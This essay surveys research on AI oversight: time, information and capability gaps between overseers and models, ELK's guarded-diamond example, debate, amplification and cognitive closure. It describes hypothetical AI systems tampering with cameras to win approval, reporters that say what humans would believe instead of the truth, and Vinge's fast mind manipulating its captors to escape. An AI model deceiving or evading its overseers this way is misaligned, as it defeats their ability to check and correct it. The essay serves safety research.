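Some evidence suggests that machines can reduce the work of review without making it worse. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test of an automated reviewer on the company's past code. The reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but presumably understood them when they investigated the incidents. If so, the bugs are examples of a time gap. They aren't evidence of how common capability gaps are, because a bug that no engineer could understand would not have been included in the test.

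AI assistance hasn't yet solved the problem of volume in code review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study based on a survey and interviews, 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. The study found no support for the idea that this removes the difficulties caused by the number of pull requests. The interviews suggest that many reviewers turned to AI because they already had too much to review.

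### When models pull ahead

All of this evidence comes from a period when people could still follow most of what models did, given enough time, so the argument weakens as models improve. Anthropic estimates that the length of task a model can reliably complete has been doubling every four months, and says that in 2027 models may be able to do tasks that take people weeks. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work by hand, a 12-hour task needs a little over an hour of review and a 120-hour task needs 12 hours. Reviews would take much longer, but the gap would still be one of time unless models started using methods that reviewers couldn't follow.

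People disagree about how soon this will happen. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter research tasks than benchmarks and forecasts suggest. If he is right, models' work will stay within human reviewers' abilities for longer. But models are already well ahead of humans on some narrow tasks. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. By April 2026, its best model was making the program about 52 times faster on average, whereas a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

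People can check that result with a stopwatch and a set of correctness tests, so it isn't necessarily hard to oversee. But it shows that a model that isn't much smarter than people overall can still be much better than them at a particular task. A dangerous action might well involve one of the tasks where the model is furthest ahead.

Researchers sympathetic to the view that the gap is mainly one of time have limited their claims accordingly. In 2025 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched a safety case for a model trained through debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In principle, people could get correct answers by breaking a question into every possible subclaim, breaking those down in turn, and asking a human judge about each of the smallest pieces. Nobody would have time to do this, so the whole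 research programme aims to use debate to get the same answers in a realistic amount of time.

The sketch covers only a system that is "not extremely superhuman". The model works on AI research inside the company that built it, on tasks that would take people 5 to 15 days, in a setting where a few mistakes should do little harm. The sketch leaves out questions that involve value judgements and favours those on which UK AISI expects people to have less systematic bias. It also assumes that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. The limit on capability is one reason for treating mistakes as low-stakes and assuming that the model can't manipulate its own training. With a much more capable model, both assumptions would need a new justification, even if the debates still worked. UK AISI doesn't think a strong safety argument is possible yet, even within these limits.

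Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from February 2026, recommends that when people hand over nearly all work on AI safety to AI systems, including the big strategic decisions, they use systems only slightly more capable than the work requires and not qualitatively more capable than the best human experts. One reason is that less capable systems are easier to oversee on any given task. The recommended systems might still work more than 30 times as fast as people, so much of their advantage would be in how much work they could do.

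Even so, the systems would be taking over work that people can't check well. Redwood Research describes this work as open-ended and conceptually confusing, with little feedback on whether an answer was right. Human experts have had years to think about it and still disagree strongly about important parts. More hours of review would probably not settle those disagreements, so some of the difficulty would remain even if the systems were no more capable than the experts. Redwood Research also raises the possibility that any system capable enough to take over this work would be extremely superhuman in some respects. In that case, developers couldn't limit the gap to one of time by stopping at roughly human ability.

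## What does a hurried overseer share with the model that an outmatched one lacks?

A programmer who has seven minutes for a three-hour code review still knows what a security hole is, where to look for one and which files they haven't opened. If someone pointed to the faulty line, the programmer would probably see the problem. A person overseeing a model that understands things they don't may have none of these advantages.

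### Five things that survive a time limit

A hurried overseer still understands the question, knows what evidence would settle it, recognises that evidence when they see it, and knows what they haven't read. Their mistakes come mostly from missing things and less often from misreading them.

Suppose a reader has five minutes to work out why a ship's captain turned back in a 5,000-word story. The reason is in a letter the captain opens near the end. Suppose also that a layperson has a week to decide whether a one-page proof in topology, a branch of mathematics, is valid. The theorem is that a "compact" set in a certain kind of space is always "closed". One line of the proof assumes that the region shared by a collection of "open" sets, possibly infinitely many, is also open. That always holds for finitely many open sets but can fail for infinitely many, so the proof is invalid.

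Anyone who reads English knows what it means for a captain to turn back. The layperson knows roughly what a valid proof is, but not what this one is meant to show, because "compact", "closed" and "open" have technical meanings here.

The reader also knows that a scene in which the captain decides, or in which somebody explains his decision, would settle the matter. A reader with five minutes can sensibly search for his name or start from the last page. An expert checking the proof would know to look for a use of compactness, which a layperson wouldn't think to do. The theorem applies only to compact sets, so the proof should use compactness somewhere, and this one never does.

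If somebody shows the reader the letter, they can confirm the answer in half a minute. Showing the layperson the faulty line achieves very little, since it looks as plausible as the lines around it. (A patient teacher might explain this particular error in an afternoon. Other errors take years of study to appreciate.)

When time runs out, the reader knows they got to page 6 of 15 and can treat their answer as a guess. The layperson has read the whole proof several times and presumably realises that they don't understand topology, but they can't say which line they most need to understand better.

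The reader's most likely mistake is to miss the letter and guess that the captain was afraid of a storm on page 2. The layperson is more likely to misread what is in front of them, for example by taking "closed" to mean "not open", although in topology a set can be both. More reading would turn up the letter but wouldn't correct the layperson's misreading.

The contrast is less clear outside this example. People who skim do misread things, and a story with a twist can mislead someone who has read nine tenths of it. Judges also know what they haven't read only if the material has an end, as a story does. A reviewer looking for security holes has no list of the ones they haven't thought of. An outmatched judge may also keep some of the five. In a well-known thought experiment, for example, the judge understands the question perfectly and still can't answer it.

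### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner can't operate it. The system's predictor uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The owner can't follow most of the actions but can watch the predicted footage and judge whether the diamond looks safe. The system then searches for actions that lead to footage the owner approves of.

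Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera, and the owner would still see a diamond on its pedestal. But the predictor must contain some trace of the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. Developers could therefore attach a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on cases in which people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answered truthfully in cases that people can't follow.

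Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. One is the *direct translator*, which converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. The other is the *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and reports that.

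Training may not separate the human simulator from the direct translator. Here v is the footage and actions, z is the predictor's internal state, and H(v) is the conclusion a person would draw. The human simulator outputs H(v), and the direct translator outputs T(z), a function of the internal state. The training labels come from people, so they are also H(v). In the easy cases people are right, so T(z) = H(v) and both reporters score perfectly. In any case that people get wrong, the human simulator still matches the label and the direct translator doesn't. Adding harder cases labelled by the same people therefore favours the human simulator.

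If people get the hard cases wrong only because they are in a hurry, developers can pay for some thorough reviews. The labels from those reviews will differ from the answers of a reporter that imitates a hurried person. The reporter might learn to imitate a careful person instead, but that does little harm as long as careful people are right. If nobody gets the hard cases right however long they look, human labels can't reveal that a reporter is imitating people.

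### Watching the footage again

Christiano and colleagues suppose that people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. Someone who wants to fool an observer thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that the camera is fine. This observer has a time gap, because at ten minutes per weakness they could check all hundred in about 17 hours and would recognise number 9 when they came to it.

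A more capable system might instead corrupt the computer's memory by exploiting transistor physics that people don't understand, under conditions that look harmless. The observer's list doesn't include this attack, so they could go through the list again, or watch the footage for a year, without finding it. Signs of the attack may be in plain view, but the observer has no reason to think they matter.

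Part of the owner's difficulty is that some evidence is hidden. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers two situations with identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which somebody has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. This is an information gap, because an owner who walked into the vault would immediately know which was which. A visit would also expose a theft that used the transistor trick. But the owner has to choose a plan before the system carries it out, and can judge it only from the actions and the predicted footage. Christiano and colleagues approve of extra sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all and people would be in an arms race with their own security system.

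Suppose the system proposes 1,000 plans. Fifty involve tampering that the owner could find in 17 hours, and another 50 involve tampering that the owner has no concept of. After 17,000 hours of checking, the owner has rejected 50 plans, approved 950 and judged 95% of the plans correctly. More time won't improve that figure. It also makes the owner look safer than they are, because the system searches for plans that win approval. If a faked picture looks better to the owner than any real result the system can achieve, the system may choose one of the 50 tampering plans the owner approved far more than 5% of the time.

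### When the model has no word for "diamond"

AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants would be honest. But training a network to acquire knowledge may take much less computation than training one that can also explain it. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might be far easier to train than a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. The assistants might then never catch up with the system in the vault.

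So Christiano and colleagues go further and imagine that people adopt the system's model of the world, whatever it turns out to be. That model might contain no diamonds or robbers. This is *ontology mismatch*, where the system represents the world in concepts that don't correspond to the overseer's. It might describe the vault entirely in atoms, and people would have to work out which arrangements count as a diamond on a pedestal. It might also work on a larger scale than people do, and predict society from principles that don't involve what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messier case, in which people wouldn't recognise much of the system's thinking as concepts.

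Mismatch makes the direct translator harder to find. Developers could try to train for the simplest reporter, because the human simulator needs a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator only needs a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But that mapping may get more complex as the predictor gets larger and stranger, while the model of human thinking stays the same size. If the mapping grows enough, the simplest reporter will be the human simulator, which reports what people would believe. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions, lists "arbitrarily severe" mismatches among the features that seem to make the problem especially hard.

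In all of this, Christiano and colleagues are deliberately searching for the worst case. They model both the person and the predictor as *Bayes nets*, networks of variables linked by probabilities, and admit that this is a simplification. They found a counterexample to every training method they proposed, but they don't claim to know which reporter real training would produce. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

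### Tractable and fundamental errors

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sorts the problems of training on human ratings into "tractable" ones, which better practice could address, and "fundamental" ones, which require a different method. Four of its categories relate to overseers.

| Problem | Class | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes from limited time, attention or care | Tractable | Better working conditions and quality checks |
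| Evaluators can't see everything relevant | Tractable | Showing them all the information the model has |
| Tasks are too hard for people to evaluate | Fundamental | Not using human feedback in this way |
| Better feedback costs more | Fundamental | The trade-off is unavoidable in practice |

The top three rows correspond closely to time gaps, information gaps and capability gaps. The survey calls the top row a marginal case, because nobody can eliminate careless mistakes completely. The bottom row is harder to classify, because a company that can't afford careful reviews is short of time, yet the survey counts that as fundamental. "Fundamental" here describes the training method and doesn't imply that no human could ever learn to do the evaluation.

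The survey supports the claim that people can't evaluate hard tasks by citing a finding that evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, despite having unlimited time. The cited study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), is weaker support than the survey suggests. The texts were stories and articles in ordinary prose, very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long, so the evaluators probably had all the concepts they needed. They had no time limit, but they were told to read only as much as they needed to write their criticisms.

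In some of the summaries, a person had planted a flaw and tried to make it hard to spot. Evaluators working alone found 27% of these flaws, while those who could also see eight criticisms written by a model found 45% in about the same time. The help didn't make them much more gullible, either. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted evaluators' criticisms valid, against 73% for those who worked alone.

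So the evaluators could often recognise a flaw once something drew their attention to it, an ability that a hurried judge keeps. To show a capability gap, Saunders and colleagues would have needed flaws that people missed even after reading the whole text closely. These errors look more like limited attention, which the survey itself classes as tractable, though it may well be right that people can't evaluate superhuman work.

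### Plain questions

Overseers might not need the model's concepts if the questions that matter for safety are mostly plain ones. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that truthful answers to such questions would be enough. An owner who learns that the diamond is gone can reject the plan without knowing how the thief got it out. People could likewise ask whether a factory in Tanzania is making drones to kill them, without understanding how the factory works. With truthful answers, AI systems could keep people safe while people grew wiser and worked out the harder questions themselves.

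This would greatly reduce what an overseer has to understand. But it helps only with understanding the question, which the vault's owner already understood. The human simulator also answers in plain language, and the owner still can't tell whether its answer is true.

Plain questions could also miss some kinds of interference. Suppose someone has put tiny machines in Bob's brain. If the machines make him say "Paris" when he is asked for the capital of France, a report that he answered from what he learned at school would be plainly false. But if the machines make him say 7 when he is asked to pick a number between 1 and 10, Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation, because people have no better account of why anyone picks 7. They treat this kind of subtle manipulation as a separate problem.

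### Do models already share human concepts?

Ontology mismatch would matter less if capable systems tended to form the same concepts as people. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that they will, because some ways of dividing up the world are useful to almost any learner. The *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that as models improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text.

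*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of the apparent convergence came from how researchers had measured it. Some measures compare the whole layout of two models' representations, and their scores rise with the models' width even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A lucky match is more likely with deeper models, because two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer models have 2,304. To correct for both effects, Gröger et al. shuffled the items so that pictures no longer lined up with their own captions, and measured how much similarity remained by chance.

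After the correction, most of the convergence in overall layout disappeared, but the models still tended to place the same items near each other. If researchers take 1,000 items and list each one's k nearest neighbours in two unrelated models, the lists will overlap by k/999 on average, or about 1% for ten neighbours. The overlap between real models was significantly greater than chance, though the distances between neighbours didn't match. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this overlap still clearly increases with scale after the correction. The dispute continues, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) argues that studies reach different views because they apply different criteria for alignment.

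Other results suggest that some of the similarity has little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random, untrained weights were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), though the score is one of the whole-layout measures and needs some caution. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found that concepts lined up well between Qwen models of different sizes but only weakly between model families. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that two models with similar internal structure needn't represent the same things.

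These studies compare models with one another, but an overseer needs to know whether models resemble people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) looked at the properties that people and 21 language models associate with abstract concepts. Different groups of people had a correlation of about 0.91 with one another, while even the strongest models reached only about 0.33 with people. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) is more encouraging. It compared models with human brain activity, and larger models were generally more similar to people, except in how they represented emotion and causality. Animacy, roughly whether something is alive, remained the most different. These differences matter to an overseer who wants to ask a model whether the people in the footage are alive and well, and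 why.

Even if a model and its overseer agreed perfectly on human concepts, part of the gap would remain. The model could understand "diamond", "robber" and "safe" as people do, and also understand transistors in a way no person does. Shared concepts should make the direct translator easier to find, because there is less to translate, but they don't give the overseer the concepts only the model has. The agreement may also come partly from shared training data, as Raugel and colleagues proposed in 2025. If so, systems that learn less from human text may share fewer human concepts.

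### Reading words inside the model

Researchers can also look for human concepts directly inside a model. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) starts from the observation that people can describe an image that comes to mind, but not the processing that turns curves on a screen into words. The accompanying paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports a similar division in language models. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how strongly an internal state inclines the model to produce each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, now or later. The estimate is averaged over a thousand prompts, so it identifies words the model is generally inclined to produce, whether or not it produces them this time.

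The resulting word lists showed that models had detected a bug in code they were reading and identified what a protein does from its raw sequence. For a model trained to write malicious code, the lists included "secretly" and "trick". When the researchers suppressed these representations, a model could still write fluently but did poorly at more complex reasoning.

This is some evidence against the messiest kind of mismatch, at least in current language models, because their harder reasoning seems to depend on concepts that humans have words for. It could also help the vault's owner more than rewatching the footage, because if "trick" appeared while the system was considering a plan, the owner could reject the plan without understanding it.

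But the standard lens finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and it misses most of the model's internal features. The researchers could tell that "trick" was a meaningful result because they knew they had trained one model to write malicious code. The owner has no such knowledge to check the list against, so if it contained only harmless words, the plan might be safe, or it might rely on something that people have no word for, which the lens wouldn't list.

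## Could any amount of time make up for what a mind lacks?

With enough study, the owner of the vault might work out the transistor physics, since people have learned many things that once looked beyond them. But people may not be able to learn everything a machine might come to know. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether some minds differ from others in kind or only in speed and memory. If only speed and memory matter, any overseer could catch up eventually, though that may take much longer than any experiment or company could allow.

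### A thousand years of being a dog

Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, asked in *The Coming Technological Singularity* whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. He clearly expected the answer to be no. He called a mind that is human-like but faster "weakly superhuman". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though he found it hard to say precisely what.

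Speeding up a mind gives it more time, so the dog is like a judge with no time limit. If Vinge is right, its accuracy on human problems levels off at a very low level, even over a thousand years.

Weak superhumanity could still defeat an overseer. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly, so that three weeks for them would be about 57,000 years for the prisoner. He had little doubt that the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. The captors might have understood the trick with enough time to think, but the prisoner would still have escaped.

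Vinge's dog example relies on intuition and doesn't show which of the abilities a dog lacks is the important one. Dogs have no language or writing, so even a dog that lived for centuries couldn't build on notes from earlier in its life. If that is the obstacle, people have already overcome it. Vinge added that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, a speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster, while a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, and needn't be faster. Bostrom supports the idea of quality superintelligence by comparing people with other animals. Even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, without the help of a vast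 civilisation, have skills that no other animal has, so much of the human advantage presumably comes from the brain itself.

This is reasonable evidence that minds of different species can differ in quality. It is weaker evidence that a further step exists above humans, because the change that separated humans from apes may be the kind that happens only once. The words "in practice" also allow the reply that humans could do the same tasks in principle, given an absurd amount of time.

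### Cognitive closure

*Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (McGinn, 1989) defines a difference in kind between minds. A type of mind is *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't be extended far enough to grasp it. A rat's mind may be closed to something that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey's mind to something that people can grasp.

The definition applies to types of mind, not to individuals. A psychology student who can't read a mammogram isn't cognitively closed to radiology, because other people with the same kind of mind have learned it. Closure is therefore a much stronger condition than a capability gap. An overseer closed to a theory will have a capability gap on any task that requires understanding it, but most overseers with capability gaps just never studied the subject.

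McGinn illustrates closure with the kind of mind the philosopher David Hume thought humans have, in which every idea is a copy of something perceived. Such a mind could watch iron rust and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of an atom, which it can't perceive, so the physical world would always puzzle it. McGinn argues that a mind can recognise a problem without being able to form the solution, much as the vault's owner understands the question about the diamond but can't answer it.

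He then argues that people are in this position with consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces conscious experience. Looking inward reveals experiences such as pain but not how they depend on the brain, and he thinks that studying the brain won't reveal this either. He adds that a full theory would also explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of finding its way by echoes. Understanding that theory would seem to require knowing what the experience is like, and he thinks people can't know that.

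The general claim needs only the premises that human minds have some particular structure and that nothing guarantees this structure suits every problem. Both are plausible, but they establish only that closure is possible, as McGinn acknowledges. He calls the long failure to explain consciousness "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". He also compares people trying to explain it to five-year-olds trying to understand relativity. Some five-year-olds come to understand relativity as adults, so the comparison doesn't show that the obstacle is permanent.

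### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, rejects cognitive closure altogether. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, he responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if human brains lack speed or memory, people can use computers, as they have long used pencil and paper. If Rees means that brains lack something else, Deutsch thinks he is claiming that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

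In the theory of computation, a *universal computer* can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that human brains are universal in this sense and that everything a physical mind does is computation. He concludes that people can understand anything any other being could.

Deutsch's dilemma is weakest where he treats "people can't explain it" as equivalent to "it can't be explained". McGinn holds that consciousness has a natural explanation that a different kind of mind might grasp. Deutsch can answer that such a mind would be running a program that people could run too, but this reply works only if running a program is the same as understanding what it computes.

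In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel said that over a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey, at which people can't find the expiry date on a driver's licence. He asked Deutsch whether these adults could come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that so large a group can't have defective hardware, meaning the brain itself. He said they lack software, meaning the ideas and habits of thought that a brain has acquired. They could learn about quantum computing, he said, but he didn't think wanting to would be enough, because a person's existing software has to be "conceptually ready". Someone who had grown up without the habit of thinking in terms of logic would have to learn much more than the physics.

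Patel objected that identical twins raised apart have similar IQ scores, which suggests that hardware affects the scores. Deutsch thought that some unmeasured feature of how adults treat children might explain the similarity. His answer is hard to refute but also hard to test, and Patel's explanation is simpler. Even so, inherited differences in how quickly people learn wouldn't show that there are subjects no human could learn.

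For overseers, Deutsch's remark about readiness matters more than the dispute about twins. Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)* records him making the same point about machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker remarked that universality assumes arbitrary amounts of time and computing power, and Deutsch added that a universal machine would mainly lack knowledge. Someone can program it to speak any language, but it doesn't come with any. So even if every human is a universal explainer, the layperson with the topology proof still needs someone to teach them topology.

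### Six thousand years for one token

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. If a model uses 200 billion arithmetic operations per token, a person doing the same calculation by hand, at one operation a second without sleeping, would need about 6,300 years to produce one token and more than three million years to produce a 500-token reply. A model of this kind performs roughly two operations per token for each of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so it would have about 100 billion parameters. Printed at 3,000 to a page, they would fill about 33 million pages.

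The calculation is finite, so in principle a person with enough time and paper could do anything the model does, but doing the arithmetic would not make them understand it. After 6,300 years of calculating without error, they would have produced one word and would still not know why the model produced it.

They also wouldn't know whether the word was right, because the calculation only reproduces the model's answer, and an overseer has to judge it. If the model would output a false report that the diamond is safe, three million years of careful work by hand would produce the same false report.

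The example is close to John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding any Chinese. A commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* applies this to Einstein's remark, which Deutsch quotes, that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. The pencil helped because the important results ended up back in Einstein's head, where he could reason with them. The commenter says that at kindergarten age he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, but he wouldn't have known what they were for or been able to work out a rule he had forgotten.

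Deutsch needn't disagree with any of this. Another commenter points out that he allows for intermediate levels of universality, which would make no sense if he thought that being able to compute anything already meant being able to explain anything. But if he doesn't think so, the result about computers isn't enough to support his argument, and he also has to assume that the human ability to form explanations is universal. The history of science is some evidence for this, though rather one-sided, because people can't list the explanations they have been unable to think of.

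Deutsch has another reply. He told Patel that if someone lacked the part of the brain responsible for mathematical insight, an artificial device could do the same job by sending the same signals to the rest of the brain. That may be true, but an overseer with such a device would have gained a new ability as well as extra time.

Saying that enough time would work in principle is therefore different from saying that a longer time limit would help. Raising a limit from five minutes to an hour multiplies it by 12. Raising it from five minutes to 6,300 years multiplies it by more than 600 million and still doesn't produce a judge who understands the answer. Even if Deutsch is right that humans can understand any explanation, a judge's accuracy might not improve between the first minute and the last hour anyone would pay for.

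### What tools and colleagues add

Most human knowledge comes from people who used notation, instruments and each other's work, not from solitary thought. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses *representational closure*, where people can never produce the true theory of something, with *psychological closure*, where they can never grasp the theory intuitively, even if they have it. McGinn's conclusion is about representational closure, but his evidence, such as how people's heads spin when they think about consciousness, concerns only psychological closure.

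Physicists use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, yet many of them say they can't make intuitive sense of a particle being in two places at once. People once found Ptolemy's model of the planets, with the Earth at the centre, perfectly intelligible, but it was wrong. Whether an overseer feels they understand an answer is therefore a poor guide to whether it is right.

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, extend the argument from unaided brains to brains with tools. No scientist could model the climate without mathematics and computers. Scientists also rely on each other. Probably no one person understands every detail of how physicists discovered the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, though the scientific community as a whole does. People can combine and improve these aids without any obvious limit. Boudry and colleagues suggest that an animal's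 mind may be like an adding machine, with rigid limits, while a human mind with its tools is more like a universal computer.

In a thought experiment meant to show how easily an outsider could underestimate people, alien anthropologists visit the Earth 40,000 years ago. They note that humans evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time. Human biology has changed little since then, but physicists now teach the subject to students.

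Their reply to McGinn is that he would have to show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, could help. That is a fair demand to make of someone who claims to know that a problem is insoluble, but it is much less help to someone who needs assurance that people will keep up with a machine. Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that they haven't shown that the mind is open to everything, and the later paper doesn't rule out that inquiry will one day end. Boudry and colleagues expect any limit to feel like getting bogged down in a swamp, with each step taking more effort than the last, rather than like hitting a wall. Even that would be a problem for an overseer with a deadline, since humans took 40,000 years to prove the aliens wrong.

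A theory that nobody intuitively grasps is also difficult to use. Boudry and colleagues describe how physics students have to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results, while experts can often sense that a conclusion is wrong before they can say why. Noticing errors is most of an overseer's job. A beginner with the right equations might be able to check a prediction line by line, but would be slow to suspect a plausible argument that used the wrong equations. An expert's sense of what is wrong takes years to develop, and reading a textbook isn't enough to acquire it.

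### Ten minutes each

The scientists who found the Higgs boson had each spent years learning their part of the work. A group whose members had no time to learn anything might not be able to do such work. Paul Christiano's proposal for overseeing AI, *amplification*, depends partly on whether it could.

In amplification, a person breaks a question that is too hard to answer directly into smaller questions, gives these to copies of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to give the combined answers. The person repeats the process with copies of the new assistant, which can take on harder pieces. If everything works, the final assistant answers roughly as an enormous hierarchy of people would, with each person thinking briefly and delegating the rest.

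Suppose that everyone in such a hierarchy has ten minutes and passes on five smaller questions, down through six further levels. That takes 19,531 people and about 3,250 hours of thought, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. If the question can be split up cleanly, the hierarchy can do that work in an afternoon.

Suppose the question requires calculus and nobody in the hierarchy knows any. One person with a year and a half could learn calculus and then answer. In the hierarchy, everyone starts afresh and stops after ten minutes, so the notes they pass around have to carry any learning. Although people can write down a great deal, a student still needs months with a calculus textbook, and it isn't obvious that 19,531 strangers who each read one page could together understand the book.

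In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the training method on algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A simple program broke up the questions in place of a person. The models learned to solve the puzzles without seeing correct answers during training. This is good evidence that the method can work when somebody already knows how to divide the problem. It doesn't show that people can work out how to divide up physics research or the task of judging whether a plan is safe.

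In *Challenges to Christiano's Capability Amplification Proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that he didn't see how people who each think for a short time could add up to something much more intelligent than any of them and just as trustworthy. People passing notes can carry out any computation step by step, but this doesn't make the result trustworthy. They could carry out the computation of a hostile mind, and their own good intentions would make no difference because they wouldn't understand what they were computing. The same is true of the person copying a language model by hand. For amplification to be safe, the people in the hierarchy must understand their own pieces well enough to care about the result, and it is an open question how much intelligence can be built from pieces that small.

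Yudkowsky published Christiano's replies alongside his objections. Christiano largely agreed that the difficulties were real but disagreed about how severe they were, and he thought that other approaches to making AI safe would have to face many of them as well. He has also suggested elsewhere that there may be a threshold. Below it, extra helpers and extra time soon stop being useful, and above it, a group can go on improving indefinitely. This resembles Deutsch's universality, except that Christiano treats it as uncertain whether people working in short stretches are above the threshold. (Researchers can ask a similar question about small AI models by giving them more computing time.)

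Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran a relay experiment in which programmers attempted puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that usually require a short program. Each programmer had ten minutes, then left their code and notes for a stranger to continue. The programmers solved only a handful of the puzzles.

That is discouraging, but a relay has drawbacks of its own. Each newcomer must spend part of the ten minutes reading what the others left, and may reasonably decide to start again. The puzzles also vary widely in difficulty. To separate the effect of handing over from the difficulty of the puzzles, an experimenter would need to give similar programmers the same total time in a single stretch.

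*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes a later Ought project in which people checked reasoning, which is closer to an overseer's job than producing it. Each participant judged a small step in an argument for a claim about a film review, without seeing the whole argument. Participants could expose some false claims by finding an implausible step. The results suggest that brief checks of single steps can catch some bad arguments, but the experiments were too preliminary to show how far the method would extend.

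The participants in both experiments already had the concepts they needed. The programmers could program, and anyone who reads English can follow a film review. Ought divided up the time, so even complete success would have shown only that a group can close a time gap by working in ten-minute pieces. A test of Yudkowsky's doubt would need a problem that requires an idea none of the participants knows at the start. It would also have to show whether the group could come to use that idea correctly when no member had long enough to learn it.

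## What happens when human judges lack knowledge instead of time?

Participants in Ought's experiments were short of time but understood the material. Studies of judges who lack knowledge are harder to run, because someone has to know the right answers. Bowman and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison, running one experiment with both handicaps.

### One experiment, two handicaps

Five people answered exam questions from MMLU with no time limit but without searching the web, and five others answered questions about stories from QuALITY with five minutes per question. Everyone answered 100 four-option questions while chatting with an AI assistant, then a different 100 without it. When given the questions directly, the assistant got 57% of the exam questions and 59% of the story questions right.

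Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of using the assistant worked. Real overseers wouldn't have this advantage. The results leave out the strongest person in each group.

| | Exam questions, no time limit | Stories, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people voting, no assistant | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
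| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people voting, with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Confident answers counted for more than hesitant ones in the votes. The "experts" on the stories were ordinary readers with no time limit, and the exam figure is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score.

The assistant helped both groups a great deal. Individuals closed similar shares of the gap to the experts, 55% on the exams and 63% on the stories. The groups' votes differed more. With the assistant's help, the exam group's vote closed half the gap and the story group's vote closed about five sixths.

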